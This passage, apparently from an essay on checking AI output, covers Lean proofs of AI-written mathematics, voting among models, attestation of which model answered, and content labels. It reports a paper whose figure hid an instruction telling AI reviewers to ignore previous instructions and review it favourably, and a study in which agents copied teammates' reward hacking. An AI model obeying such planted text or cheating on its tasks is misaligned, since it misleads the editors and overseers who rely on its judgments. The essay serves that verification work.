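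Some of OpenAI's Lean code also proves something other than the headline claim. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the Xena Project's finding that, for around 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers who see Lean code beside a paper may assume that it covers everything.

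Even a correct formal proof of the right theorem doesn't show that the written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a short proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot was supposed to translate this argument into Lean, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

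Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one place the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean code needs five, so the code proves a weaker bound. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch matters a great deal to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper, but hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

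The hardest disagreements are over whether a theorem answers the question people asked. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, objects that the official description of the prize problem excludes this weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes other properties. Running the proof checker, Lean, again can't settle this objection. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, on the same blog, the outside experts who assessed the work mainly checked that the code matched the written claims.

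When a theorem uses only familiar terms, the human part of the checking can be very quick. In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written argument that the answer to a 60-year-old question of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck was no. Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* recounts that Buzzard refused to read it and asked for Lean code, and 1,076 lines arrived four hours later. He first looked through the file for commands that might delete his own files, because a Lean file is also a program. He confirmed in under five minutes that the statement used only definitions from Lean's standard library, that it asserted a counterexample, and that the proof compiled.

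The checker can be wrong too. The security company Trail of Bits used a bug in Lean, since fixed, to produce a tiny bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) points out that Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this proof included an extra axiom that amounted to trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a user can run a proof through more than one. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that the versions' bugs may not be independent, but a false proof would still have to pass every version the user runs.

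*Asking the Right Question* (2026) suggests that as models' arguments exceed what human reviewers can follow, formal proof can reduce the reviewers' job to checking that the formal statement is the intended one. This again follows Clark and Wilson's division between certification and enforcement, but leaves people much less to certify.

### Answers without a certificate

Most of what people ask language models for, such as advice on whether a company should lease or buy its vans, has no such checker. A program can confirm that every quotation in a summary appears in the original, but not that the summary kept the most important clause. A forecast can eventually be compared with what happened, but usually after somebody has acted on it. Even then, one dry day doesn't refute a 70% chance of rain. It should rain after about 70% of such forecasts, but checking this tests the forecaster and gives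 little evidence about tomorrow.

One common substitute is to ask another model to judge the answer, but a judge that reads language is as open to prompt injection as any other model. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph, telling any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and be favourable. A journal published the paper, and the publisher later retracted it.

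An ordinary program is better for checking any part of an answer that can be checked mechanically. Looking up whether a cited paper exists is easy, for example, but it isn't done reliably. An audit of nearly 2.5 million medical papers found that about one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The lookup can't show whether the paper supports the claim, so somebody still has to read it.

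### Voting among models

Another substitute is to ask several models and take the most common answer. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues measured this across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random mistakes would coincide a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

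Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent and random, an answer they agreed on would be wrong about 2% of the time. If instead both are wrong on 10% of questions, and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, an agreed answer would be wrong about 8% of the time. That is still better than the 20% error rate of either model alone, but agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if the errors were independent.

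In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues similarly found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes became more alike as models improved. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested, but unless the trend has reversed, voting gives less protection among today's models than it did among those.

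Models that work together can also come to share a fault. Sumer Vaid's November 2026 paper, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, reported 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating to get a good score without doing the task properly. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

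Vaid's experiments tested cheating rather than honest mistakes, but they suggest that when models vote on an answer, each should respond before seeing the others' work, as independent referees do. If agents discuss a question first, their votes may provide no more evidence than a single vote. Disagreement among models that answered separately also helps the user see which answers most need a person's attention.

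### Proving which model answered

A user may at least want to know which model produced an answer. A company selling access to a large model could secretly substitute a cheaper one, and a faulty processor could corrupt the calculation without anyone noticing.

One method uses cryptographic proofs. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, which works like a fingerprint. With each answer it sends a short proof that a model with this fingerprint produces this output from this input. The proof need not reveal the parameters, and checking it takes far less work than running the model. Producing the proof is very slow, because the provider must turn every step of the calculation into equations that the proof covers.

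Hardware attestation takes much less computation. The processor hashes the software loaded onto it and signs a report of the hash with a secret key from its manufacturer. The user compares the hash with the expected one. Alternatively, a checker who has the model's parameters can recompute some of the answers. In TOPLOC, a 2025 method from the company Prime Intellect, the provider stores a 258-byte summary of the model's internal numbers for every 32 tokens. The checker recalculates the numbers and compares them with the summary, allowing for small rounding differences between machines.

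| Method | Published cost | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | Up to 15 minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model (2024); 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter one (2025) | Cryptographic assumptions, and that the fingerprint belongs to the right model |
| Hardware attestation | Usually under 7% extra time on Nvidia's H100 chip (2024) | The chip's manufacturer, and that nobody has extracted the key |
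| Repeating a sample of answers | Roughly in proportion to the share repeated | The checker, who must have the parameters |

Attestation is weakest against the company running the model, which is the party the user is most likely to doubt, because that company has physical access to the server. In October 2025 university researchers showed that someone with such access and under $1,000 of equipment could extract keys from Intel's and AMD's secure processors and forge attestations. Sampling detects repeated substitution of a cheaper model much more reliably than a single substitution. If a checker repeats a random 1% of answers, a provider that always substitutes has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 answers undetected, but a provider that substitutes only once, on an important answer, has a 99% chance of going undetected.

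None of these methods shows that an answer is true. A sabotaged answer from a model with a backdoor would still come with a valid proof, and so would an invented citation, because the proof establishes only that a particular model produced a particular output.

### Labels on content

People who see an AI-generated picture online usually have no contact with whoever ran the model. C2PA, a standard from an industry coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, attaches a signed record to a file. The record contains a hash of the content and lists what made it, such as a particular camera or AI image generator, and any later edits. Signing and checking take very little computation.

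The label shows that the holder of a certain key made these statements about this file. Anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot, and many websites strip it from uploads, so you can't tell where a picture came from by the absence of a label. The signer can also be fooled. In 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer used a camera's multiple-exposure mode to combine a picture it hadn't taken with a new shot, and the camera signed the result. Even a genuine label on a genuine photograph doesn't help much if somebody staged the scene.

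When nobody can check an answer, knowing which model produced it can still help a user decide whether to believe it. People trust a weather service because they have compared thousands of its forecasts with the weather, but that record is useful only if the next forecast comes from the same service. A model can build a similar record on forecasts and other answers that events eventually settle. Proof that the same model gave today's answer lets a user rely on that record, which would not apply if the provider had quietly swapped the model.
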